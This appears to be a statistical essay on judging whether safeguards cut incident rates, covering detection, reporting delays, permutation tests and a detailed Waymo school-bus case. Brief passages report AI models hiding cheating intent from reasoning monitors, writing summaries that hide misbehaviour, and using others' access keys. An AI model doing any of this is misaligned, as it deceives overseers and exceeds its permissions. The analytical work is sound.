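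A safety change can also reduce detection. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI notes that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. If new training teaches a model to stop stating this intention but not to stop cheating, D falls and θ stays at 1, so the recorded rate falls just as it would if the training had worked. Similarly, if the developer counts attempts, a safeguard that blocks an action and ends the agent's run after the first attempt keeps any later ones out of the record, even if the model is as willing to misbehave as before.

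Changes in reporting rules can also change the incident count when the models' behaviour hasn't changed. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers didn't intend. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of behaviour observed over the previous six months. A chart of incidents by publication date would therefore show a spike that day, even if nothing unusual happened then. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc. It had often saved up several cases for one report or put them in the documents accompanying a new model, which would make the published count jump at model releases. Under the new framework, any employee can flag a case for investigation, so published incidents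 may well become more frequent even if the models improve. OpenAI warned that the six reports don't indicate how often misalignment occurs.

#### Reporting delays

Delays in discovering incidents bias the test in the safeguard's favour, because the most recent incidents are the most likely to be missing. Mediafax reports that OpenAI took 22 days to discover the altered summaries and ten days to discover that a model had used other people's access keys. If every incident took 22 days to discover, an analyst working at the end of a four-week period would see only those from its first six days.

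The delays in public databases are longer. In Abraham and colleagues' data on driverless cars, the average was 170 days. A few very long delays account for much of that average, and in the distribution the researchers fitted, half of the incidents appear within about 17 days. With that distribution, an analyst in the twelve-week example would see, at the end of week 12, 67% of the incidents from the first eight weeks and 43% of those from the last four. A safeguard with no effect would appear to have reduced incidents by about 35%. The chance of finding at most one of eleven incidents in the last four weeks would rise from 7.5% to 21%.

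Waiting before running the analysis reduces this error only if the delays are stable. If the developer speeds up its investigations when it adds the safeguard, incidents from before and after the change will have had different chances of being recorded.

#### Media reports and mandatory reports

Abraham and colleagues compared driverless car incidents in the media-based AI Incident Database with California's official collision record. The state requires companies testing driverless cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Over the 85 months compared, the database had at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for delays raised it to 0.20 at best, which was not statistically significant.

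The study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also used fixed rules to assign each month to one of six phases from the level and trend of the counts. The phases range from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phases assigned from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect, was 0.062.

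The sources were bound to disagree in 46 of the 85 months. The database had no incidents in those months, which put them in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, and the official record had no months in that phase. The sources agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, which is still poor, since about eight would be expected by chance. They also cover different events, as the official record includes minor collisions in California, while the database favours newsworthy events and includes some from elsewhere. The low kappa therefore reflects more than reporting bias, but it still means that the database is a bad guide to the number of collisions.

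The timing of changes matters most for a before-and-after test. A method for finding abrupt shifts found five in the official record and three in the database, but only two matched. The database did not show the shifts in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023. The study links these to changes in testing during the pandemic and to the suspension of the driverless-car company Cruise. A test of the database's counts around those dates could easily have missed a real change in collisions.

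Reading the individual reports worked somewhat better than applying the rules. The researchers used incidents from June 2022 and October 2023 to identify Cruise's arrival in California and its departure as turning points. These incidents came six and two months after the nearest shifts in the official record. But the researchers already knew the industry's history, so it isn't clear how well the approach would work on an unfamiliar system.

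In its second case, the study finds that deepfake risk fell significantly after a TikTok policy in August 2020 (p = 0.002), while later measures such as the EU AI Act had no effect on the risk or seemed to increase it. But the raw number of deepfake incidents was near zero until 2023, so the 2020 fall probably results largely from the study's adjustments for media attention and the popularity of deepfake tools. The later laws and declarations are also unlikely to have caused more deepfakes. Better tools were spreading at the time, and they more plausibly led to both the rise in incidents and the new laws.

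### Safeguards that arrive together

When a developer ships several safeguards at once, the test measures their joint effect. If three safeguards together give a rate ratio of 0.2, one of them may have caused the whole reduction. One may also have raised the incident rate, since a safeguard that doubled the rate and two others that jointly cut it by 90% would give the same ratio. An analyst who tests one safeguard and overlooks the other two will credit it with the effect of all three.

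OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack changed nearly every term in the expected count. The company moved its training systems into stricter sandboxes and cut them off from the internet, which should lower θ. It also expanded monitoring, which raises D. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* adds that OpenAI paused some of the workloads that could run code or reach the internet and put its largest planned training run on hold, which lowers E. The company also added training controls to discourage deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. If OpenAI recorded fewer incidents that autumn, relabelling the weeks could not show how much each measure contributed.

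Comparisons between models often bundle several changes in the same way. Mediafax reports that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of its monitored summaries during training, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. This 87% fall is measured with a proper denominator, but the two models can differ in far more than any one safety measure.

Sometimes the developer only needs to know the joint effect, for example to decide whether to keep the whole package. The joint effect is not enough when one safeguard has much greater drawbacks than the others. False positives are one such drawback of Claude Fable 5's controls, and a developer would want to know which controls were worth the false positives they produced.

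### Safety changes that follow a spike

Launching a safeguard right after an incident, or in response to a bad month, breaks exchangeability. Waymo's software fix for cars that illegally passed school buses, for example, followed a series of reported violations. After a bad month, incidents are likely to fall whatever the developer does, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Suppose a service averages five serious incidents every four weeks, independent of one another and with no underlying trend. At the end of each four-week period, the developer adds a safeguard if there were nine or more. Counts that high occur by chance in about 7% of periods, and those periods average 9.8 incidents. The next four weeks will again average five, so a safeguard that does nothing will appear, on average, to have cut incidents by about half.

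The conditional test doesn't protect against this. If the developer compares the four weeks before each safeguard with the four weeks after it, a test at the 5% level will show a significant reduction in incidents 21% of the time even when the safeguard does nothing. Relabelling weeks has the same weakness.

A longer "before" period reduces the error. If it also includes the eight weeks before the spike, the apparent reduction falls from about half to less than a quarter. Leaving the four bad weeks out of the comparison removes nearly all of the error if the spike was only chance. But if the spike came from an attacker or a bug that would soon have gone away anyway, it may also have affected the weeks on either side. Staff may also look harder for incidents after a bad month, which raises D and makes the safeguard look less effective. This error is in the opposite direction to the first,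 but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

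## Did Waymo's software fix reduce illegal passing of school buses?

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, updated its software in November 2025 after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. In Austin, Texas, cameras on the buses recorded 19 such violations in the 13 school weeks before the update was complete, and six in the next 13. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall of that size (68%). But violations continued at about one a week for two months after the update and then stopped, so something else may have caused much of the fall.

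### The fault and the fix

Waymo designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a new release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

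| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release that introduced the fault |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | First known event caused by the fault |
| 25 September to 14 November | Dates of the 12 citations that Waymo ties to the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on its cars in stages |
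| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

The release with the fix also contained other changes to how the cars behave around stopped school buses, so a before-and-after test measures the combined effect of all the changes. Waymo found the fault while investigating a rise in illegal passes, so some regression to the mean is likely. This is less of a concern than usual because the engineers found a specific cause.

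The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was already investigating. It had opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October after a media report of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

### Austin's violations

The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. A contractor screens the footage, and the district's police decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's owner. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on 20 November, lists 19 violations since the school year began. Five occurred after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place. The district took these five as evidence that the updates didn't work. But Waymo had only begun installing the fix on 5 November,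 so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software.

NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* adds that the district had counted 12 violations when it first complained on 29 October, and that the last of the 19 was on 14 November. The later reports give individual dates:

- 1 December, in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.
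- 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.
- 14 January, in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate.

Particle.news's *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* gives 12 December instead of 13 December. The 13th was a Saturday, so the 12th is more likely, but both dates fall in the same week, so a weekly test is unaffected.

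Published totals differ mostly because they come from different dates. The 19 violations plus the five dated ones up to 12 January make 24, which is the district's figure for mid-January. Particle.news reports about $7,200 in fines, which at $300 each also makes 24. The violation on 14 January brings the total to 25, the number of tickets The Texas Tribune (2026) reported on 9 March. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives 23 for late January, which is probably one or two too low. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times from November 2026, still gives 19, which had been out of date for eleven months.

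Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more event, on 25 March. The table stops at 6 March, the end of the last full week before the count of 25. It is based on the assumption that schools closed for Thanksgiving week and for two weeks at Christmas.

| Period | School weeks | Violations | Violations per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 28 October | 10.4 | 12 | 1.2 |
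| 29 October to 4 November | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 5 to 14 November | 1.6 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 17 November to 16 January | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 19 January to 6 March | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The counts in the first two rows could be off by a few, because footage takes time to process. The district learned of three violations only between 18 and 20 November, although the latest of the 19 violations had happened on 14 November.

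### The test by school week

The conditional test uses only the totals. If the cars met buses equally often in both periods, the one-sided p-value is 0.007 and the estimated rate ratio is 0.32 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.82). Extending the later period to 27 March, with the violation of 25 March included, leaves the estimate at 0.32 and lowers the p-value to 0.005.

Relabelling whole weeks is safer if violations cluster, but it needs a count for every week, and the totals above give the first 19 violations only in blocks. There are 10,400,600 ways to choose 13 of the 26 weeks. If the early violations were spread as evenly as the totals allow, the p-value is 0.002. If the first 12 came in four weeks of three each, the next two in a single week and the last five in another, the p-value is 0.05, and more extreme clustering would raise it further. The exact p-value could be calculated from the record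 of individual violations that the district attached to its letter.

Both tests assume that the weeks would have been exchangeable without the update, which is doubtful because the rate rose through the autumn. It possibly rose because the faulty release reached most cars only in mid-September, because Waymo was driving more in Austin, or because staff were looking harder. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district began checking its footage for Waymo cars only after the Atlanta incident.

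### How the choice of weeks changes the answer

The conditional test gives very different results for other defensible comparisons:

| Comparison | Before | After | Rate ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 19 in 13 weeks | 6 in 13 weeks | 0.32 | 0.007 |
| Baseline starts on 22 September | 12 in 8 weeks (assumed) | 6 in 13 weeks | 0.31 | 0.013 |
| Two weeks of staged deployment left out | 12 in 11 weeks | 6 in 13 weeks | 0.42 | 0.062 |
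| "After" starts on 5 November | 14 in 11.4 weeks | 11 in 14.6 weeks | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Analysis stops on 16 January | 19 in 13 weeks | 6 in 6 weeks | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Stops on 16 January, holidays counted as school weeks | 19 in 13 weeks | 6 in 9 weeks | 0.46 | 0.062 |

#### The start of the baseline

The main comparison starts on the first day of school, so its baseline includes about a month in which few cars had the faulty release. Starting the baseline on 22 September compares the fix with the faulty release. The second row assumes that 12 of the 19 violations happened after that date. The true number could be anywhere from seven, which would give a p-value of 0.19, to 18, which would give 0.0003.

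#### The staged deployment

From 5 to 17 November, some cars had the fix and others didn't. These two weeks also had the highest rate of violations. The fix looks effective if they are counted as "before", but most of the fall in violations disappears if they are counted as "after". Leaving them out seems most reasonable and gives a p-value of 0.062. The p-value would be 0.026 if the two violations between 29 October and 4 November both happened before the omitted weeks began.

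An analyst who knew which software version each car was running could include these weeks. They would be the most informative in the record, because cars with and without the fix were driving around the same buses on the same days.

#### Holidays

Cars can only pass stopped school buses in weeks when the buses run. There were nine calendar weeks between 17 November and 16 January, but only six school weeks. An analyst working in mid-January who counted calendar weeks would have found a p-value of 0.062 instead of 0.28, only because the three holiday weeks would have counted as weeks without incidents.

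#### The quiet weeks after January

In mid-January, two months after the fix, there was little statistical evidence that it had worked. The evidence in the main comparison comes from the next seven weeks, when the cameras recorded no violations. If the violation rate had been constant after the update, the chance of all six later violations falling in the first six of the 13 weeks would be about 1%. That figure overstates the evidence against a constant rate, because the mid-January split was chosen after looking at the data. Still, every car had the fix by 17 November, so any effect should have started by then rather than in mid-January.

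A later change is one possible explanation. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Waymo tested two cars with seven school buses for four hours in a district parking lot in early December. It may have used the results to improve later software. It may also have improved its remote assistance, or its cars may have met fewer buses.

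A longer record has the same problem. In November 2026 Waymo stated that it had received no school bus citations since March. If the violation on 25 March was the last in Austin, there were seven violations in the roughly 24 school weeks between the fix and the end of May, which would give a rate ratio of 0.20 and a p-value of about 0.0001. But Waymo could have changed other things during those months, so this is better evidence that its cars improved than that the fix improved them.

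### Encounters with stopped buses

All these calculations measure exposure in school weeks, which is crude because a violation is possible only when a car meets a bus that has stopped with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) therefore asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus.

Miles are a worse denominator because Waymo's total, about two million a week in October 2025, includes driving when school buses aren't running, such as on Saturday nights. If the company expanded its evening service, violations per mile would fall even if the cars behaved no better around buses.

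Comparing violations per vehicle is even less reliable. Harris (2026) compares just over 100 Waymo cars in Austin, which had 25 violations, with 2.1 million vehicles in the wider area, of which one in 263 had illegally passed a bus. Harris concludes that Waymo's figure is 65 times worse per vehicle. But a robotaxi drives for much of the day, and many of the 2.1 million vehicles rarely go near an Austin school bus, so the comparison may well exaggerate the difference many times over.

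Waymo hasn't published usable data on how often its cars encounter school buses. In January 2026 its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). If the figure was 5,000, and Austin's cars met buses as often as the rest of a fleet of about 3,000, Austin would have had around 160 encounters a week, and the violation rate would have fallen from 0.9% of encounters to 0.3%. These figures are guesses, but they show how much more a reader could learn from encounter counts than from a count of citations alone.

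Growth in the fleet would make the fix look less effective than it was. If encounters per week rose by half after the update, the rate ratio would be 0.21 instead of 0.32, and the p-value 0.0003. If they halved, perhaps because Waymo had its cars avoid school routes, the rate ratio would be 0.63 and the p-value 0.22. Encounters didn't fall to zero, because Waymo refused the district's request to stop driving when buses were running. National fleet counts are little help in estimating the change. NHTSA's October figure of 2,000 cars was a rough estimate, and neither it nor the 3,067 cars covered by the recall is specific to Austin.

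### Citations of human drivers

The same cameras also catch human drivers, in far larger numbers. Weekly citations of human drivers could correct for some of the missing information, because they would fall to zero in the holidays, drop if cameras broke, and lag if the contractor fell behind on screening. Dividing Waymo's violations by these citations would remove these effects, provided they are equal for Waymo and human drivers.

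The number of citations issued to human drivers is a reasonable stand-in for the number of school days and for whether the cameras were working, but not for how often Waymo's cars met buses. If Waymo doubled its Austin fleet, its violations would probably double while the human count stayed the same. Human behaviour also changes. School Transportation News reports that violations in the district fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 after the current camera system arrived. If they kept falling, Waymo would look worse by comparison.

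Even for that limited purpose, the analyst would need weekly figures, because the published totals are too inconsistent. NewsNation reported more than 6,700 citations between August and about the start of December, or nearly 500 per school week. Harris's ratio implies about 8,000 by early April, which leaves fewer than 100 per week for the four months in between. The two totals probably count different things. If they were comparable, Waymo's share of citations would have risen after the fix, from 0.28% to 0.46%, which would reverse the conclusion.

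The human figures also don't show whether Waymo's cars are better than people at stopping for buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars were better after the November update. The district's police replied that about 98% of drivers who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo had 24. The comparison is fair if all the cars count as one driver because they share the same software, but one human driver encounters fewer buses than a hundred cars do. Violations per encounter, for both humans and Waymo, would answer the question directly.

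### NHTSA's recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The new investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and noted that it had received no citations since March.

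NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix doesn't show that the fix failed, because its summary gives neither the number of incidents nor the exposure. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the opening document marks the total counts as confidential and lists only eight citations from the Austin district, which had counted 19 by November 2025.

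Let E₀ be the number of encounters before the fix and E₁ the number after it. If detection was equally good throughout, the expected number of later incidents exceeds the expected number of earlier ones when

θ × E₁ > E₀, or θ > E₀/E₁

About 36 school weeks passed between the fix and the recall query. The "before" period had 13 if it began with the school year in August 2025. If traffic was steady, a majority of incidents after the fix then suggests only that θ was above 13/36, or 0.36, which is compatible with any fall in the weekly rate of less than 64%. For example, 40 incidents before the fix and 60 after it would mean a fall from 3.1 a week to 1.7, or 46%.

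The length of the "before" period matters a great deal. NHTSA asked Waymo for incidents going back three years. If its count covers all of that time, there could have been more encounters before the fix than after it, and a majority of incidents after the fix would then suggest that the rate rose. Waymo also finished the fix only a month into NHTSA's investigation. Waymo, the schools and the press did almost all of their watching for these incidents after that, which would make later incidents more likely to be recorded.

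Waymo's reply is weaker evidence that the November update worked than it first appears. If there were no incidents after March 2026, all the incidents after the fix occurred within about 15 school weeks. If they were also a majority of all the incidents, that would suggest a θ above 13/15, or 0.87. Fewer incidents since March would therefore imply a smaller fall in the rate during the four months after the update. This doesn't follow if uncited incidents continued after March. They may have, because not every incident leads to a citation, and the first known event caused by the fault didn't lead to one.

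Atlanta's figures are tiny, but they also show no clear improvement. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six violations from May to 11 November 2025, and Blad reports a total of nine by 29 January. Three more in eleven weeks that included the holidays is not an obvious fall, though some may have come from footage that the schools checked late.

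### One kind of incident, several causes

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus. According to NTSB's preliminary report, the car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the software, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

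On a bus camera, this looks much like the fault Waymo had fixed, because in both cases the car stops and then drives on too early. But the November update, as Waymo described it, kept the software from prioritising the avoidance of obstruction over staying stopped for a bus, so it could not be expected to correct a wrong answer from a person.

Other causes were probably present before the fix too. Waymo tied only 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone had 19 violations by 14 November, so at least seven of those had another cause, or one that Waymo hadn't identified. The number is higher if some of the 12 citations came from Atlanta, where violations began in May, months before the faulty release.

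If all 12 came from Austin, then seven violations in the 13 weeks before the fix was complete had other causes. There were six violations of all kinds in the 13 weeks after. A fix that only removed the fault, and removed it completely, would leave about seven on average, so the totals fit that explanation well. The timing fits less well, because a steady rate of seven violations per 13 weeks would produce none in seven weeks only about 2% of the time.

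A test that counted only violations caused by the fault would be much better at detecting an effect. If the fault caused 12 violations before the fix and none after it, with equal exposure, the p-value would be 0.0002. The test requires a cause for every violation, including the later ones, and only the cause of the one on 12 January is well documented. NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version and causes of each incident, which is the information the test needs. However, Waymo has an interest in the result, so the people assigning causes ideally wouldn't know whether each incident happened before or after the fix.

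### A lower rate and an adequate remedy

A recall remedy can lower the rate of violations and still be inadequate. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus every time, and Waymo promised in the recall that its cars would remain stationary. On 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, one of its cars passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. If the old fault caused this violation, the remedy was incomplete, even if the rate had fallen by 90%. Conversely, the remedy could have removed the fault completely while remote-assistance errors kept the overall rate high.

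People also disagree about what the standard should be. The district wanted Waymo off the road during bus hours until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers, and its safety board considered how often humans illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when there is proof that its software is breaking traffic laws. Waymo could, for example, have put safety drivers in the cars while it worked on the problem. A precise rate ratio would help with that decision, but Waymo and the district would still have to agree on how many violations are acceptable while the company improves its software.

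## How can past data be analysed when shocks are shared?

Waymo's update reached all its cars within two weeks, so the past data have no lasting comparison group of cars without it. Most records of safety changes have this limitation. An analyst can still make some allowance for shared shocks, but every method needs another assumption in place of the exchangeability of all weeks, and most methods reduce power. The twelve-week example, where relabelling whole weeks gave a p-value of 0.091, illustrates the size of that reduction.

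### Relabelling within one model's lifetime

Suppose a new model replaced the old one after week 4. The first four weeks then come from a different system, so the analyst relabels only the other eight:

| Week | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | before | before | before | before | after | after | after | after |
| Incidents | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

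There are 70 ways to choose four of these weeks. One choice contains no incidents and 12 contain exactly one, so the p-value is 13/70, or 0.186. The test now requires only that weeks with the same model be exchangeable with each other. The reorderings of these eight weeks still form a group, so the earlier proof of validity applies.

The drawback is that the comparison leaves out six of the eleven incidents. Even if week 10 had also been free of incidents, the p-value would have been 5/70, or 0.071, so no result in the last four weeks could have reached the 5% level.

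The p-value depends heavily on the release date. If the new model had arrived after week 2, the p-value would have been 17/210, or 0.081. If it had arrived after week 10, weeks 9 and 10 would have been the only usable weeks with the safeguard, and the p-value would have been 15/45, or 0.33. A service with frequent small updates has many possible cuts, so the developer should decide in advance which kinds of update require one.

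If the new model and the safeguard both arrive at the start of week 9, all the old model's weeks are "before" and all the new model's weeks are "after". The real labelling is then the only one allowed, so the p-value is 1.

### Circular shifts

Free relabelling ignores the order of the weeks, which matters if one bad week makes the next more likely to be bad. Circular shifts preserve the order. The analyst keeps the "after" label on four consecutive weeks and slides that block along the record, continuing from week 12 to week 1:

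| First week labelled "after" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the four weeks | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Only the real position gives a total as low as 1, so the p-value is 1/12, or 0.083. It couldn't have been lower, because there are only 12 arrangements. A test at the 5% level needs at least 20 weeks.

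Shifting the block by days instead of weeks would give 84 arrangements, but many would be nearly identical, because moving a 28-day block by one day leaves 27 of its days in place. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) describes the same problem in brain recordings, where small shifts barely change a signal whose neighbouring values are similar. Recordings shorter than a few minutes usually contain too few distinct shifts for the method to work.

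Circular shifts also need more than stationarity, which means that a stretch of weeks has the same probability distribution wherever in the record it starts. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC** (2026) points out that the distribution must stay the same under the shifts themselves, which treat the last week and the first as neighbours. Take the earlier process in which half of all weeks are bad and each week has an 80% chance of matching the one before. It is stationary, but the circular shifts of a four-week record are not equally likely:

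| Order of the weeks | Probability |
|---|---|
| bad, bad, good, good | 0.064 |
| bad, good, good, bad | 0.016 |
| good, good, bad, bad | 0.064 |
| good, bad, bad, good | 0.016 |

If a useless safeguard is introduced in week 3, the first order shows the largest fall, and the test gives it a p-value of 1/4. But among records with one of these four orders, that order occurs 40% of the time. A trend distorts the p-value more. If counts decline smoothly, the lowest are in the "after" weeks at the end of the record, so the test would give its smallest possible p-value whether or not the safeguard worked.

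Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025), in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection*, work out how far such tests can go wrong in the related problem of deciding whether two detectors registered the same event, such as a gravitational wave. They compare the real match with matches between different times. If the two records are independent and stationary, the false alarm rate can be about four times the nominal level for an event in the middle of the record. There is no useful limit on the rate for an event at the end, which is the case that matters to a developer testing a recent safeguard.

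The guarantee improves if the records also "mix", meaning that distant periods are nearly independent. The false alarm rate is then at most the nominal level, plus a term for any remaining dependence, plus

4(τ + Δ)/(T − Δ)

where T is the number of periods, the event lasts Δ + 1 periods, and τ is the gap after which the dependence has faded. For a four-week event, this last term stays above 0.05 until the record is 243 weeks long, even with τ = 0. The bound is a worst case. In simulations with 100 periods, the test worked well at the end of the record when dependence faded quickly, but not when it lasted.

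A check that finds no clear serial dependence is not enough to justify relabelling weeks freely. In the twelve-week example, the correlation between one week's count and the next is −0.10, but its standard error is about 0.3, so the true value could easily be 0.4. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (Romano and Tirlea, 2020) identifies a subtler problem. Weeks can be uncorrelated and still dependent, and an ordinary permutation test for correlation can then have the wrong false alarm rate even in a very long record.

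### Products that the safeguard did not touch

Neither method can separate a safeguard from a model release in the same week. For that, the analyst needs something that the release affected and the safeguard didn't. Suppose the developer has two other products that use the same model, have steady traffic and never received the safeguard:

| Week | Service with the safeguard | Average of the other two | Difference |
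|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Incidents fell by 80% in the service and by 60% in the other products, where they went from 1.25 a week to 0.5. If the release changed the risk by the same factor everywhere, the analyst can remove its effect by dividing the service's rate ratio by that of the other products. The estimated rate ratio for the safeguard is then 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

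The calculation used for Fisher's cups of tea also gives an exact test here. Of the 35 incidents across the three products, 11 were in the service and five came after the safeguard. If the safeguard did nothing and incidents are independent, those five are a random draw from the 35. The chance that at most one of them belongs to the service is then 0.49, so almost no evidence remains that the safeguard worked.

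This comparison reduces power even when there was no shock, because the test also has to allow for chance variation in the other products. If the other products had continued at 1.25 incidents a week each, the p-value would have been 0.12, compared with 0.075 from the service's own counts.

The main assumption is that the shock has the same proportional effect on everything compared. This is plausible for two regions that run the same model, but much less so for two types of incident. For example, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5 in ChatGPT, the rates of hateful and violent responses moved in opposite directions. An analyst who used hateful responses as the comparison would have concluded that a useless filter for violent requests prevented 83% of incidents.

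The safeguard must also have no effect on incidents in the untouched products. It will look better than it is if attackers blocked in one product move to the others and raise incidents there, and worse than it is if engineers copy it to those products.

### One treated region among many

When many units, such as regions, did not receive the safeguard, the analyst can reassign the treatment label across regions instead of across weeks. The analyst calculates the change in the incident rate for every region. The p-value is the share of regions, including the treated one, whose rate fell at least as much as the treated region's. If one of J regions was treated, the p-value can't be below 1/J. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/3 for the three products above and 0.05 for 20 regions.

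This approach assumes that regions, rather than weeks, are exchangeable. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) describes the trade-off between comparing units and comparing periods. Comparing units allows any dependence over time, because each unit's record is reduced to a single change, but the units' random variation must be alike. If units differ or share shocks, periods can be compared instead, provided that behaviour is stable over time.

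Rates vary more in regions with less traffic, so regions are rarely alike. Suppose there are 20 regions, changes in their rates follow a normal distribution, and the safeguard does nothing. If the treated region has a quarter of the traffic of each of the others, its change has twice the standard deviation, and it shows the largest fall about 19% of the time, instead of the 5% expected if all the regions were alike. If it has four times the traffic of each of the others, it shows the largest fall only about 0.4% of the time, so the test would miss most real improvements. Alvarez and colleagues describe a correction by Bruno Ferman and Cristine Pinto, which uses the untouched regions to estimate how variation depends on size and rescales each change by that estimate. It needs many untouched regions and can correct only for differences that the analyst has measured.

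Rare incidents are also a problem because a region without any can't improve. If 11 incidents are spread over 20 regions, at least nine regions have none. Splitting a service into more regions lowers the smallest possible p-value but leaves less information in each region.

Standard regression software does not solve this problem. In a simulation by Alvarez and colleagues with one treated unit and 100 untreated ones, a common test at the 5% level raised a false alarm 84% of the time, because a single unit gives no information about its own variability. With five treated units, the rate was still 15%. *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) offers an adjusted permutation test for a few groups of very different sizes. But the test relies on each group's average being normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for a region with two or three incidents.

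### Safeguards adopted at different times

When several teams adopt the same safeguard on different dates, its effect is easier to distinguish from the effect of a model release that reaches all of them in the same week. But if the dates weren't chosen at random, the early adopters may differ from the rest. For example, teams with bad incident records have more reason to adopt the safeguard early.

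Shaikh and Toulis (2021), in *Randomization Tests in Observational Studies with Staggered Adoption of Treatment*, deal with this by estimating how likely each unit was to adopt first. They use a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for studying the time until an event. In this model, the probability that unit i is the first adopter is

ωᵢ = exp(Xᵢβ) / [exp(X₁β) + … + exp(Xₙβ)]

where Xᵢ describes the unit when the first adoption happens, for example by its recent number of incidents, and β measures how strongly that affects adoption. The analyst computes the test statistic for every unit as if it had been the first adopter. The p-value is the total probability of the units whose statistic is at least as large as the real first adopter's.

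This total always includes the real first adopter's probability of going first. If one of five teams had the worst record and was three times as likely to go first as each of the others, its probability was 3/7. If it did go first, the p-value can't be below 3/7, or about 0.43, however much its record improved afterwards.

In simulations where the same characteristic affected both adoption and outcomes, treating all units as equally likely to adopt first gave false alarm rates of 14% to 21% at the 5% level. Using estimated probabilities instead kept the rate close to 5%, but the rate reached 18% in some cases where adoption followed a different pattern from the one in the model.

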